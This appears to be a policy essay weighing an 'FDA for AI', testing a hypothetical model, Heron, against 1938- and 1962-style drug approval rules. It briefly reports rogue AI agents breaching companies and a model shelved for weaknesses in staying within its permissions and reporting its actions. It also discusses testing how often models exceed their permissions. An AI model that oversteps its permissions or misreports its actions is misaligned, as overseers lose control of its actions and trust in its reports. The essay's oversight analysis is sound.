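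Some harms from AI are easier to name than they were in 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, writes that the voluntary testing framework came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Testers can now look for a kind of failure that has already happened, although a handful of incidents is weak evidence of how often it will happen again.

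Tests can apparently produce evidence good enough to act on. IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests raised concerns about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still had weaknesses in keeping to its permissions and reporting its actions. But OpenAI made this decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model.

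### A hypothetical model under a 1938-style rule

Suppose a developer builds a general-purpose model called Heron and applies on 1 March to release it. If the law copies the 1938 deadlines, the developer can release Heron after 60 days, on 30 April, unless the regulator objects. If the regulator postpones the date, the developer can release it after 180 days, on 28 August.

The law first has to define the product. The weights are the closest equivalent to a drug's molecule, but customers use them with safety filters and tools, such as a web browser. People who download the weights can remove the filters. A single application should therefore cover the weights, the safeguards, the tools and the form of release. A reviewer could then approve Heron as an online service but reject it as a download.

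In June, after the release, the developer corrects some wrong answers, lets customers train Heron further on their own data, and gives it software to operate a computer unattended for days. The software may well add the most risk of the three changes, even though it doesn't change the weights. Under the 1938 Act, an old medicine could become a new drug if its label suggested a new use or a larger dose. An AI law could likewise treat a model as a new version if it is given new tools or allowed to work unsupervised for longer. The developer could list small corrections in a periodic report, as drug companies do with minor manufacturing changes.

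A drug had to be safe for the uses on its label, but Heron has too many uses for that standard to work. The regulator would have to name particular dangers and set a limit for each. It might ask how much Heron helps an untrained person to make a biological weapon, or how often it exceeds its permissions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based partly on interviews with 20 experts, suggests borrowing the FDA's "endpoints", which are outcomes that the regulator and the firm agree to measure before a trial starts. "Safe" would then mean safe from the listed dangers, and the list could omit a serious one. Thalidomide looked fairly safe before anyone asked about its effects in pregnancy.

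Adequate testing of Heron could include attacks by outside experts, tests with the filters off, and long tasks with the same tools that customers will use. If Heron fails each task with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that Heron fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

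To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. They could run that many on software, though not in a drug trial. But the calculation is valid only if the trials resemble how customers will use the model, including customers trying to cause harm.

The regulator would not assess whether Heron was useful. If its small staff missed the review deadline, Heron would go on sale by default, and the government would then have to show that Heron was unsafe.

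### The same model under a 1962-style rule

Under a rule like the 1962 one, Heron would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, even if the 180 days ran out. If the regulator planned to refuse approval and took all the time the law allows, a hearing might not begin until 26 December. If approval took 23 months, the American average for the 14 drugs GAO examined, Heron would come out in February, almost two years after its developer applied, and the developer would probably have built a better model by then.

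The developer now also has to prove the benefits it claims. Suppose it says Heron can repair routine software faults without supervision. Researchers could assign similar faults at random to Heron or to human engineers, and have graders judge the repairs without knowing who made them. They could check the repairs again some months later for new problems. Such a study would be adequate and well controlled, and it might be cheaper than a drug trial.

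"Effective" is harder to define for the model as a whole. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that makers of general-purpose systems are less likely to make specific, testable claims. Heron's developer could claim only that it answers questions, and easily pass review. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses not on its label, and most uses of Heron would also be off-label. The regulator could respond by choosing a few common uses itself and asking for evidence on each.

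Evidence of a model's benefits would let reviewers weigh them against its risks, as Kelsey tried to do with thalidomide. A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears most of the risk, but if Heron helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used it. Heron's skill at fixing software is a poor reason to expose them to that danger, so requiring proof of effectiveness would probably help more with AI products for medicine or hiring than with catastrophic risks.

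New versions would cause more trouble under an approval rule than under the 1938-style rule. If every change needed approval, customers would have to keep using a model with a known security flaw until the agency approved the corrected version. The law would need a quick route for changes that only reduce risk, and someone would have to check that each change did only that.

### Use before release

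The developer's staff might have been using Heron for months before 1 March. They could have given it access to company systems, shared it with business partners, or used it to help build its successor. A law that covered only release would not apply to any of this, much as the review of drug applications did not cover the thalidomide tablets that Merrell sent to doctors for "investigation".

The 1962 conditions on human testing suggest how to fill the gap. The developer would have to run basic safety tests, the counterpart of animal studies, before its staff connected Heron to internal systems. It would keep records of what Heron did, tell the regulator which partners had access, and report serious failures. It might need separate permission to use Heron in building the next model. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a stranger whose network Heron breaks into cannot consent to taking part.

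Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new regulation but thinks it would be practical, in principle, to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. He is more doubtful about a ban on AI that improves itself, because it is unclear whether using a coding agent to improve a training process would count.

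Disclosure avoids some of these difficulties. A plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would make developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to notify regulators before large training runs begin. Neither requirement would stop a dangerous project, but officials would at least know it existed.

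### The case for an "FDA for AI"

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) made an early and detailed case for approval before release. He proposed a new federal agency that would approve certain algorithms once their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use, with adequate protection against misuse. He argued that complex algorithms resemble drugs because ordinary buyers cannot judge their dangers and harms are hard to trace to their cause. He concluded that lawsuits and bad publicity would correct mistakes too slowly.

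Tutt also drew on the FDA's history, arguing that Congress strengthened drug law only after people had been hurt and that it should act on AI before that happens. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* uses the sulfanilamide deaths to make a similar argument and adds that review helped the public trust medicines. The weak point in Tutt's proposal is its reliance on "intended use". His examples included self-driving cars and surgical tools, which have fairly clear purposes, but a frontier model has no similarly clear purpose.

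The most useful point from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, is that FDA review made drug companies find out how their products worked, whereas AI companies have little reason to study their models and publish what they find. The institute also thinks regulators have the most power just before a product enters the market. Fines are less of a threat, because the largest technology companies can treat them as an ordinary expense. The institute does not say whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

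The Ada Lovelace Institute makes many of the same arguments but disagrees about what to review. It wants an approval gate for the underlying model, since a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. The AI Now Institute thinks review works best for particular applications, and that testing the underlying model may be impossible because nobody knows all its uses in advance. The two positions partly overlap, because the Ada Lovelace Institute would also leave risks that depend on context to the regulators of each field. A government can test a model for hacking skill before anyone builds a product with it, but it can test an AI medical adviser properly only with patients and doctors.

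### Objections and replies

Developers sometimes update AI systems weekly or even daily. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the free-market research group R Street, argues that many formal assessments would be out of date before they were finished. This is a good argument against reviewing every update, but a weaker one against reviewing only new models and major increases in what a model can do, which are much less frequent. Even then, a review that took as long as drug approval would be a serious burden.

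*Favour to large firms.* R Street also warns that established companies could capture the regulator and help write rules smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The AI Now Institute accepts that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter duties for small companies with few users. Legislators could also exempt developers below a set level of spending or computing power, although models built below that level can be dangerous too.

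The voluntary framework of 2026 already gives large companies an advantage. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that only the big companies had read the unpublished rules, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Published standards would at least let small developers see what they had to meet.

The two institutes disagree about who should pay for review. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees so that the regulator has enough money to be independent. The AI Now Institute points out that the FDA must account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage. Congress could reduce that leverage by setting the fees itself and barring companies from negotiating how the agency spends them.

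*Open-weight and foreign models.* Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably get the copies back. That makes review before release more important for these models, but it also lets a single foreign developer undermine an approval rule by putting a file online. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that cloud companies and websites that host models should remove dangerous ones. Removal would make these models harder to find and run but would not stop a determined user.

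R Street expects strict rules to drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell agree that AI rules need more international coordination than drug rules do. They also note that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but gradually became stricter, and American rules did not loosen to match. The size of the American market probably gives foreign AI companies a similar reason to comply with American rules, but only if they want to sell there.

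Peltzman and later economists found that the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs, and requiring approval for AI models could delay useful products in the same way. Supporters can reply that a frontier model may harm people who never chose to use it, so buyers' own judgment protects the public less well than it does with medicines. This reply justifies reviewing models that could cause widespread harm, but not making every chatbot developer prove that its product works.

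R Street prefers to rely on existing agencies, several of which can already recall unsafe products. It also argues that algorithms are a form of speech, which could expose an approval law to First Amendment challenges. The AI Now Institute also takes this risk seriously, and suggests that a law might be safer from such challenges if it regulated the sale of AI products and not their marketing.

### Lighter tools from drug law

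Congress could copy other parts of the FDA's work without requiring approval, and incident reporting is perhaps the easiest. Drug companies have to report side effects, and the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed requiring AI developers to report harmful failures, including near misses. Reports would help regulators learn which dangers to test for, but officials can combine the reports only if they know which version of a model was involved and what tools it had. The institute also finds that the FDA's incident reports catch fewer risks than its reviews of products before sale.

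Inspectors could check whether a developer ran the tests it described and kept its weights secure. Like FDA inspectors in a drug factory, they would need access to staff and to records, including test results and logs. Inspections would partly address the secrecy that worries Carpenter and Ezell, but the government does not yet employ many of the experts needed to carry them out.

How well recall works depends on how a model is released. A developer can switch off a model it runs as an online service in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Switching off a model that hospitals or power companies depend on could also do harm, so a regulator would need to plan for that.

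California's SB-53 relies mainly on transparency. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. Another option is a regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a federal agency. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on this model. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government office, but the companies it supervised would probably have more influence over it.

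A company regulated only in these ways could still release an untested product. But these tools could supply some of what approval needs, such as agreed tests and trained inspectors. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency, then tightening the requirements as regulators learn. Carpenter and Ezell also see value in learning from lighter rules, but point out that the worst harms might come first and be hard to recover from.
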